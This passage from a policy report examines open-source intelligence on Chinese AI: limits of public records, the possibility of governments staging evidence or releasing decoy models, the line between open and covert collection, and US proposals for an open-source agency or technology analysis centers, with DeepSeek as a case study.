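The third premise is often false for large physical objects. The cooling units at Horinger are visible from space whether or not the local government posts its building records. Foreign records can also sometimes replace Chinese ones. Victor points out that Taiwan's defense ministry and journalists aboard Philippine coast guard ships report on Chinese operations near Taiwan and the Philippines. For AI, the accounts of foreign chip suppliers and court cases about smuggling can fill the same gap.

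Substitutes rarely provide quite the same information, though. Satellite images can't show who owns a company, so the closure of the registries was a serious loss for anyone tracing a company's military ties. Pessimism about open sources is probably justified for hidden ownership and much of military AI, but not for large data centers or any model that its developer wants foreigners to use.

### Staged evidence

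Documented cases of a government faking evidence about its AI program to mislead foreign analysts are hard to find. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful deception would be missing from the record too. Inflated claims meant for other audiences are easier to find.

In 2003 Chen Jin, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, presented a signal-processing chip called Hanxin as a Chinese breakthrough. Investigators concluded in 2006 that he had faked it, and news reports described workers removing the markings from Motorola chips. Chen wanted research money from Chinese officials, but a foreigner who believed him would also have overestimated China's chip designers, much as CIA analysts overestimated the Soviet commission on interplanetary space.

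The Chinese government has published misleading material on other subjects. Victor cites the political scientist Jennifer Pan, who observed that the Communist Party had party and state organizations write social media posts as if they were ordinary citizens. Those posts were aimed mainly at Chinese readers, but a government that can organize such a campaign at home could try one abroad. Most analysts think the published defense budget significantly understates actual spending. Economists disagree more about the growth figures. One very skeptical consultancy estimated 2023 growth at about 1.5 percent, while Beijing had announced 5 percent.

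Releasing weights makes it hard for a developer to exaggerate its model's abilities, but the developer can still appear weaker than it is. A government that wants its rivals to relax could order a laboratory with a model near the frontier to keep that model secret and release one that is eight months behind. Foreign evaluators would test the released model and correctly report the eight-month gap.

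Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 percent estimate that the laboratory is close to the frontier (all the numbers here are made up). A laboratory that is close would normally have a 10 percent chance of releasing such a weak model, and one that is behind would have a 70 percent chance. The release lowers the analyst's estimate from 50 to 12.5 percent.

Now suppose the analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a laboratory close to the frontier would be under orders to release a weak model. The probability of a weak release from such a laboratory becomes

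$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37$$

and the estimate falls only to 35 percent. The suspicion has nearly tripled the answer without any new evidence about the laboratory.

The 30 percent is probably too high for a commercial laboratory. The company would lose customers to rivals with better models, and many employees would know why. It could not put the strong model in a public product without letting outsiders test it. The government would also have to restrain every other leading laboratory, since one strong release would show what Chinese companies could do.

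Keeping the best model at home and releasing nothing new is simpler than releasing a decoy. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese officials discussed options that included keeping the most capable future models inside the country. Neither approach would fool an analyst who treats the best released model as only a minimum estimate of the country's capability.

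Evaluators have some chance of detecting a decoy if it is a weakened copy of the strong model, because further training on a modest number of examples may restore abilities that the developer suppressed. This won't work if the developer trained a separate, weaker model as the decoy.

A government might also want to exaggerate the capabilities of its domestic chips to persuade US officials that export controls are pointless. This would be harder to expose than a false benchmark score, because a model's weights don't show which chips it was trained on.

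### Sources the target does not control

Agreement among sources is weaker evidence when one organization could have arranged all of them. Suppose an analyst has five reports that a laboratory has finished a large domestic computing cluster. Each report would appear with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.3 if it were false. If the reports are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is $3^5 = 243$, which would raise a 30 percent estimate to 99 percent.

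Now allow a 5 percent chance that, if the claim is false, the government has staged all five reports. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.9^5}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.3^5} \approx 11$$

and the estimate reaches only 83 percent. More reports of the same kind would hardly help. Even a hundred of them could not push the ratio above 20, because a 5 percent chance of staging always remains.

One source outside the government's control can be worth more than several within it. Beijing can direct the organizations that produce job advertisements, local news stories and building records about a Chinese data center, but not a foreign company that sells satellite images. It could still build a false site, but it would have to buy the cooling equipment and run the fans. Analysts should therefore look for evidence that would be expensive to fake, or that comes from someone who would gain by exposing a fake, such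 as a commercial rival.

### When collection stops being open

Analysts are tempted to get around the restrictions on a closed database. Pulju quotes Mark Lowenthal, who wrote in 2001 that open-source intelligence differs from other intelligence disciplines only in its use of texts and in not being clandestine. By that standard, the same document may or may not count as open-source intelligence, depending on how an analyst obtains it.

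When a registry shows a company record only to users in mainland China, whether obtaining it counts as open-source work depends on the method. Reading a copy that a library abroad saved before the restriction plainly counts. Connecting through a server in China to look like a local user involves some concealment, though many people do the same to watch foreign television. Opening an account under a false name is more deceptive. An analyst who pays a friend in Shanghai to download the record has in effect recruited a human source, and breaking into the registry's computers would be hacking.

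The friend in Shanghai would bear most of the risk. In April 2023 China passed a counter-espionage law that let officials treat more activities as spying. BNN Bloomberg reported that authorities had also targeted the local offices of the consultancies Bain, Mintz Group and Capvision.

An agency that buys a record from a data broker may receive it as ordinary commercial data and never learn that the broker paid someone in China to copy it. ODNI's requirement to trace commercial data to its original source is therefore especially important for Chinese records that were once open.

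A record obtained covertly is also harder to share, because citing it could expose the person who copied it. An agency would do better to treat obtaining such a record as clandestine collection from the start, with the legal review and protection for helpers that this requires.

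## Whether open-source work needs its own agency

Open and clandestine collection would be easier to keep apart if different organizations did them. The CIA does both, and for more than twenty years people have proposed moving open-source work out of it, or out of the secret agencies altogether. The 9/11 Commission only drew an open-source agency on a chart, inside the CIA, so Scott (2024) is generous in crediting it with recommending one in *Why the U.S. Intelligence Community Needs an OSINT Agency*.

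The usual case for a separate agency goes roughly like this:

1. Open sources can answer a large share of the questions policymakers ask.
2. Agencies that exist to collect secrets undervalue open sources.
3. A coordinator who doesn't control budgets can't correct this.
4. A new body could.

In *Debating Open Source*, Favere (2024) reviewed the published debate after 15 years as an open-source officer and found only a couple of authors who dismissed open sources for intelligence work. People disagree about how much open sources can answer and whether reorganizing would help.

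### The 60 to 80 percent estimates

At the CIA's June 2024 roundtable, Jason Barrett of ODNI said OSINT could satisfy 60 to 70 percent of US intelligence requirements, according to Pulju. Brad Ahlskog of DIA suggested the share might be as high as 80 percent.

The wording of Barrett's claim varies. In *Open Source at a Critical Point in History*, a response from the CIA directorate that houses the Open Source Enterprise, Richard quotes him as saying that OSINT "can help address" 60 to 70 percent, which is a much weaker claim. A news article that names a laboratory's new director helps address a question about the laboratory's plans without answering it.

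The higher figure has a long history. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank whose leaders include the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, repeats it in a chapter on intelligence reform. SCSP's *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition* puts over 80 percent of needed information in public or commercial sources, and its supporting footnote begins with Herman Croom's 1969 article. In 1991 David Gries wrote that open sources already provided 80 percent of analysts' information. Gries and Ahlskog were measuring different things, since Gries meant the information analysts had and Ahlskog meant the questions they could answer. The figure is probably a rule of thumb, because it has stayed at 80 percent from the age of printed journals to the age of commercial satellites.

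Even an accurate percentage would treat every question as equally important. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials have ten questions about a foreign AI program and open sources can answer seven. If each of the other three, such as what the best unreleased model can do, matters five times as much to the decision, the share weighted by importance is

$$\frac{7 \times 1}{7 \times 1 + 3 \times 5} \approx 0.32$$

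Nobody can do this calculation with real weights, because the intelligence community can't measure how much policymakers value an answer to each requirement. The estimates also don't show how many of the questions agencies already answer by other means. A budget official would need to know how many more questions an extra million dollars of open-source work would answer.

Carmen Medina, a retired CIA deputy director of intelligence, has proposed getting better evidence by having a group of open-source analysts compete for several years against the regular output of people with top-secret clearances (Merchant, 2023, *Congress to the intel community*). She expects the open-source group to be competitive on most days. SCSP similarly proposed that small teams inside each agency compare public data with classified reports. The closest precedent is the Aspin-Brown Commission's trial in the 1990s,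 which covered a single subject.

Such a contest would be fairly easy to run on foreign AI. Both teams could forecast when specific Chinese laboratories will release models and how well those models will do on a private test, and judges could score the forecasts without knowing who wrote them. Answers about models that are never released would be harder to score.

### The first warnings of COVID-19

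Supporters of open-source work often cite a review of early COVID-19 reporting that Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee released in December 2022. The Democrats found little sign that the most secret collection had given policymakers anything valuable in the first weeks. Officials relied on public reporting, diplomatic cables and medical experts.

The first activity the House Intelligence Committee could find was on 31 December 2019 at the National Center for Medical Intelligence, a DIA unit in Maryland. An analyst there put a notice from ProMED, a public disease-alert service, into the unit's open-source tracking tool and considered whether to issue a warning. According to CNN (2022), the unit published one that day. On 24 January it estimated a roughly even chance of a global pandemic within four months.

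The episode is good evidence that specialists can give early warning from public information. But the committee's main complaint was that agencies had been too slow to redirect their clandestine collection. They issued the first order for the whole intelligence community on 29 January, and without secret reporting they could not answer some of policymakers' most important questions. The lack of useful secrets in January may therefore show only that the agencies had not looked for them. A summary by House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2022) recommends both investing in OSINT tools and redirecting secret collection faster, especially to find out what the Chinese government is hiding.

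The review is also weak support for a separate agency. The unit that raised the alarm belonged to a secret agency, and it succeeded because its staff understood disease. The committee thought the unit's place inside the Defense Department gave it too low a profile. To fix this, the committee proposed a center for global health security at ODNI, which would group people by subject instead of by type of source.

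### Why analysts cite secret reports

The evidence for the second premise is mostly testimony, but there is a lot of it. A roundtable participant said that the templates analysts use to list their sources for the President's Daily Brief encourage a short list and favor reports an agency has formally issued. An analyst who has read forty Chinese articles and two secret reports may therefore cite only the secret reports, and anyone who later counts citations would conclude that the articles contributed nothing.

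RAND's *The Intelligence Community's Deadly Bias Toward Classified Sources* (2021) criticizes analysts for leaving public data out of their routine work even when it is available. According to CSIS's *The IC's New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*, new analysts also hear the advice "don't chase CNN", meaning they shouldn't slowly repeat what the press has already reported. The advice is sensible for breaking news but a bad rule for a provincial tender that no American newspaper has covered.

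Amy Zegart, who later co-wrote the Hoover study of DeepSeek's authors, and Michael Morell, a former acting CIA director, blame the CIA's structure. In a passage that Favere quotes, they compare leaving open-source work at the CIA to "keeping the air force within the army". The comparison is only partly apt, because every analyst reads public material, while most soldiers don't fly aircraft. A separate service could encourage analysts elsewhere to leave that reading to it.

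Chris Rasmussen is a Defense Department intelligence officer who created Tearline, a public website for unclassified intelligence reports. He thinks "culture" is too vague an explanation. In *How Open Source Limitations Must Be Overcome* (2024), he argues that analysts have no official open-source report to cite. Agencies supply datasets, librarians' notes and collection summaries, which carry less weight than a finished report with an agency's logo. He proposes that ODNI host a line of unclassified reports. Analysts would write the open version first, then add a classified annex to address any questions it left unanswered.

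This overstates the gap somewhat, since Ahlskog and Randy Nixon of the Open Source Enterprise said their units already produced reports from open sources alone. The idea is still attractive because it wouldn't require a new agency or many new people. Rasmussen points out that the intelligence community has tens of thousands of analysts, while five of the largest American news organizations together have 10,000 to 13,000 reporters and editors. In 2023 he argued for an independent agency, but in the 2024 article he accepts that existing organizations could do the work.

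Some of the neglect of open-source work comes from readers of intelligence. President George W. Bush called secret reporting the "good stuff", and a few roundtable participants thought many officials still feel that way. Nixon said the preference fades as officials gain experience. Even William Usher, the roundtable's advocate for a new agency, concedes that customers rarely ask for unclassified assessments. He writes in *The Case for Creating an Open-Source Intelligence Agency* (2024) that they want the best analysis from whatever sources are available.

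### Control of the money

Usher complains that agencies have no duty to share the data they buy, so the government often pays for the same data several times. Another weakness of the present system, according to Pulju, is that agencies can divert money from their open-source budgets to other purposes. Three people familiar with the Open Source Enterprise told Merchant that it had cut its own budget for several years in a row before 2022.

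But stronger control was tried from 2006 to 2012, when a directive gave an ODNI official power over open-source work in every agency and protected the DNI Open Source Center's budget. In 2008 the Congressional Research Service still found military units working in isolation and analysts who trusted secret material more than open sources. Two years may have been too short to change their habits, but the episode makes it doubtful that budget authority would be enough.

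Central control might not save much money either. Nixon and Ahlskog said that earlier attempts to reduce prices by centralizing purchases had achieved little, and that they already couldn't afford all the commercial data that agencies wanted. A company with the only good database of Chinese tenders has little reason to lower its price when five buyers become one, and it may charge that buyer more for the right to share the data.

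A new director would also have trouble locating the money already spent on open-source work. According to Federal News Network, the House committee's 2026 bill states that a significant amount of intelligence funding doesn't appear in the budget documents that agencies send to Congress. Agencies have had to produce audited accounts since 2014, but only one has had a clean audit. Barrett and Nixon acknowledged that agencies may record open-source purchases under other headings, in which case an order to transfer "OSINT funds" could miss much of the spending.

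### The four models at the roundtable

The organizers asked four speakers to make the best case for different approaches, so the speakers may have taken stronger positions than they would have on their own.

| Model | Advocate | Size | Main attraction | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced federation | Emily Harding | More money and staff, no figure | Little disruption | Coordinators lack formal authority |
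| Public-private consortium | Kristin Wood | About $20 million to run | Keeps up with new data and tools | Too small to change much |
| Privatization | Sam Gordy | Fewer government staff, more money | Can expand quickly when needed | Savings may go to profits |
| Open Source Agency | William Usher | 2,000–3,000 people, over $1 billion | Equal rank for OSINT | Slow and disruptive to set up |

Harding, of the Washington think tank CSIS, wanted to keep the present system and strengthen the Open Source Enterprise's leadership of it. Each agency could still fit open-source work to its own needs, such as supporting a combat unit or the president. She doubted that a new agency would get more money or authority than the existing units. Richard, who defends the same arrangement, estimates that a new organization would need six months to a year to settle its roles. He has a stake in the outcome because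 his directorate would lose the Open Source Enterprise to a new agency. Even a year of confusion would be a fairly minor drawback for an institution that might last for decades.

Wood's consortium would be a nonprofit organization with a few intelligence officers and 20 to 30 people from the private sector. It would look for useful data and tools, check sources, set prices and pass data to the agencies. The $20 million would presumably not pay for much data. A larger problem is that companies in the consortium might help judge and price what they sell. Wood ran a commercial data platform in early 2023, and by the time of the roundtable was advising technology start-ups and venture capital firms, some of which could benefit from the consortium.

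The consortium and the agency aren't mutually exclusive. Pulju notes that the consortium could be attached to an agency. Usher and Wood had promoted the consortium together in The Cipher Brief's *The Intelligence Community Can Tackle Open Source Data in a Hyper-Connected World*.

Gordy, president of the US branch of Janes, would hand nearly all open-source collection and analysis to companies, leaving the agencies to concentrate on secrets. Janes sells this kind of intelligence and already supplies parts of the Joint Staff directly. It rates the access and reliability of some 700 people who give it information. Gordy argued that companies working without classified facilities have lower costs and can add staff in a crisis. Skeptics replied that the government would have to pay for public material it now collects itself. Some also worried that foreign governments might arrest private collectors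 as spies. That is a real danger in China, where authorities have already targeted the local offices of foreign consultancies.

Gordy's argument is stronger for foreign AI than for most subjects. Much of the best public work on Chinese chips and data centers comes from Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis, and an agency would be foolish to ignore it. But a private group chooses its own questions and can stop work if it loses funding. The government also needs its own experts to notice when an estimate it bought is wrong. Frederick Kagan, who oversees widely read open-source reports on the war in Ukraine, told Merchant that agencies should learn to use this outside work instead of trying to buy it.

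### What Usher's agency would do

Usher's Open Source Agency would be the 19th member of the intelligence community. Its model is the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates spy satellites but leaves most of the analysis to others. The new agency would buy and organize public and commercial data, evaluate tools and teach open-source methods. Its director would report to the DNI and could approve, change or block other agencies' data purchases. Most employees would work on unclassified systems without security clearances.

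A billion dollars is about 1.2 percent of the administration's $81.9 billion request for the National Intelligence Program. Spread over 2,000 to 3,000 people, it is $330,000 to $500,000 each, so much of it would presumably go to data and technology. Participants at the roundtable agreed that the total intelligence budget was unlikely to grow, so the money would have to come from other intelligence disciplines. Nobody seriously suggested which.

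To avoid fights with existing analysts, Usher's design would not have the agency write its own assessments at first, so it would not immediately address Rasmussen's complaint that analysts lack an official open-source report to cite. The director's power to block purchases could also slow urgent work. A China specialist who learns that a company database is about to close to foreigners may not have time to ask another agency for permission.

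A single open-source agency would also raise security concerns. One participant joked that anyone could guess the government's intelligence priorities in about ten minutes. That is probably true of broad subjects such as Chinese AI, but not of individual searches. In November 2026, Starks and other journalists reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified system the CIA and ODNI used for open-source analysis. An agency that handled everyone's open-source questions on unclassified networks would be an even better target.

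Some advocates go further and would put the agency outside the intelligence community. The Cipher Brief's *Establishing an Independent Open Source Agency Without Security Clearances* proposes remote work and few clearances, so that secret programs could not absorb the agency's staff and reports. Such an agency could share its findings widely. But it would know less about which questions secret sources had failed to answer, and it would struggle to obtain records that foreign governments had closed. SCSP notes that access to these records may require a real name, a local telephone number or an official identity number.

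Favere argues that nobody has explained the need for open-source work clearly enough to justify major disruption. Advocates also tend to skip practical questions that divided the Open Source Enterprise, such as whether its officers should mainly be data analysts or experts in languages and cultures. A new agency would have to settle the same questions. Still, Favere doesn't conclude that the present system is fine, and thinks half measures are unlikely to work.

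An agency of this size is hard to justify on the present evidence. There is good reason to believe that secret agencies undervalue open sources, but much less reason to believe that a new agency would make analysts and officials value them more. Medina's contest and Rasmussen's reports would cost far less and provide some of the missing evidence.

### Two centers for foreign technology

A center devoted to foreign technology would be a smaller change. *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, by Chhabra, Hannas and two other CSET researchers, proposes an independent body like the National Science Foundation. It would analyze foreign science from open sources and help the government decide what research to fund, where to cooperate with other countries and how to detect unwanted transfers of technology.

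Chhabra and colleagues argue that the center should be outside the intelligence community because Title 50, the part of federal law that governs intelligence agencies, makes it hard for those agencies to share information with outsiders or to compare foreign capabilities with American ones. The limit on comparisons is a serious handicap for work on AI, because judging how far behind China is requires assessing both countries. A civilian center could ask American companies about their models and publish the comparison, though the companies might refuse to answer.

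CAISI already does part of what such an agency would do, by publishing comparisons of Chinese and American models. It does not appear to follow Chinese papers, job advertisements or data centers as systematically. If CAISI hired a few dozen people who read Chinese, it might achieve much of what CSET wanted without a new institution.

SCSP's proposed National Techno-Economic Intelligence Center would focus on economic threats and responses to them. It would use AI to process economic data, make forecasts, warn companies about threats such as theft of their technology, and look for ways the United States could use its own economic strength. SCSP left open which part of the government would sponsor it. The center would be separate from the general open-source organization that SCSP recommended in the same chapter.

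| | CSET's center | SCSP's center |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Science and technology | Economics, finance and technology |
| Place in government | Independent, outside the intelligence community | A sponsor within the government |
| Main users | Officials who fund and protect research | Economic policymakers and companies |

Both organizations have an interest in the result. CSET does the kind of work its proposed center would do, and SCSP exists to promote American technological competitiveness. But they are also familiar with the subject, which is a reason to take their proposals seriously.

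### How China reads foreign science

CSET's main example of a successful system is China's. According to CSET, it rests on statutes from 1958 that supported the development of China's nuclear weapons. The central government directs the system, but separate organizations at national and local levels do the work. Collectors gather foreign publications and other open material, which analysts turn into answers for particular "customers". The organizations measure their own performance carefully, and the profession has more than a dozen journals.

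The Chinese word *qingbao* can mean "intelligence" or "information". CSET suggests this may be one reason Chinese officials don't treat open material as inferior to secrets. China's top leaders also take a personal interest in the system and rely on it for national decisions, which may matter more than the word's double meaning.

Estimates of the size of China's open-source workforce differ. Chhabra and colleagues give more than 60,000 collectors and analysts. CSET's study of the Chinese system gives about 100,000 workers, but includes "field operatives", which probably explains some of the difference. The two counts may also cover different years or organizations, so the gap of roughly 40,000 can't be taken as the number of field operatives.

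Neither figure is a good guide to how many people the United States needs. The Chinese system helps transfer foreign technology as well as track it. American companies and universities follow foreign research for their own purposes, and nobody counts their staff as intelligence workers. CSET replies that the United States has to monitor China's transfers, which narrows the difference in workload. That is fair, but monitoring transfers should take far fewer people than carrying them out.

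A country that is catching up can also gain more from reading its rivals' research than the leader can. CSET responds that the United States no longer leads in every field. Its share of the world's research and development spending fell from more than two-thirds in 1960 to less than one-third. The United States still leads in AI, so its analysts read Chinese papers partly for ideas but largely to judge how close China is.

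### Would either center have helped with DeepSeek?

The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article from early 2025, lists signs that intelligence analysts could have noticed. In 2023 Chinese media profiled DeepSeek, its goal of general AI and its new 1,950-square-meter office in Beijing's main technology district. Hangzhou, where the company is based, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan ($34.2 million) a year toward computing costs.

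These signs seem stronger in hindsight than they were. At ten square meters a person, the office would hold about 200 people, which is not unusual for a technology company. The subsidy was a reason to watch every AI developer in Hangzhou. DeepSeek's cluster of 10,000 chips and its price cuts in May 2024 were much stronger evidence.

Noticing DeepSeek depended more on the method used than on which institution did the work. CSET's own 2023 ranking of institutions by papers on general AI was a poor guide to who would build China's best models, and CSET's center would probably have missed the company if it had relied on similar counts. If it had tested each new Chinese open-weight model, it would have found DeepSeek by the spring of 2024.

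CSET's center might have helped most after DeepSeek released R1. Its staff could have explained publicly, within hours, what the widely quoted cost of about $6 million did and did not include. An intelligence agency is less used to making such statements. Some investors who had missed the explanation in DeepSeek's own report might have listened.

A techno-economic center with access to secret reporting could have investigated the number and type of DeepSeek's chips, where public evidence was weakest. Its findings might have helped officials decide how to enforce export controls. But if the findings had come from secret sources, the center could not have used them to calm the stock market.

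Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek had surprised them. Yet the Cipher Brief article mentions reports that some Pentagon employees had used its chatbot as early as the fall of 2024. If those reports are right, someone in the government knew about the company, but the information either didn't reach senior officials or didn't seem important to them. The medical intelligence unit had a similar problem in 2020. Either center could have reduced this problem by giving a few specialists a direct route to senior officials, though neither could have made those officials pay attention.

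### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

The Cipher Brief article proposed that the DNI turn ODNI's existing Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology into a techno-economic center with power to produce all-source analysis and plan collection. The center would also be the intelligence community's main contact with technology companies. The National Intelligence Council, which writes estimates for the whole community, would prepare regular assessments of important technologies and brief Congress and the public every year. ODNI has since cut much of its staff, and it is unclear whether the office survived.

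A 19th intelligence agency looks unlikely. Myre (2026), in *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community*, reported in September that critics accuse President Trump of dismantling much of what the government built after the 2001 attacks. The House's open-source bills would improve budgeting and coordination without creating a new agency, and Defense One (2025) found that companies that sell open-source data were lobbying for the first bill. Those companies might be less supportive of an agency that could veto data purchases, although a single buyer would also give them one place to sell.

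The AI title of the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would not create a center to monitor foreign programs. One section would start a three-year pilot at the NSA to share intelligence and threat information with leading AI developers. Another part of the bill would stop ODNI from using one of its main accounts to support analytic work by nonprofits that take money from a foreign government, with exceptions for some governments. That could limit who joins a consortium like Wood's.

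Section 709 could do more for work on foreign AI than its title suggests. It would require the DNI to analyze the risks of an export license for AI technology at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants it. To judge the risk of selling chips to a foreign laboratory, analysts have to estimate what the laboratory already has and what it could train with more. They would have a regular customer for such estimates and a deadline for each. Like the House's measures, the section will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.
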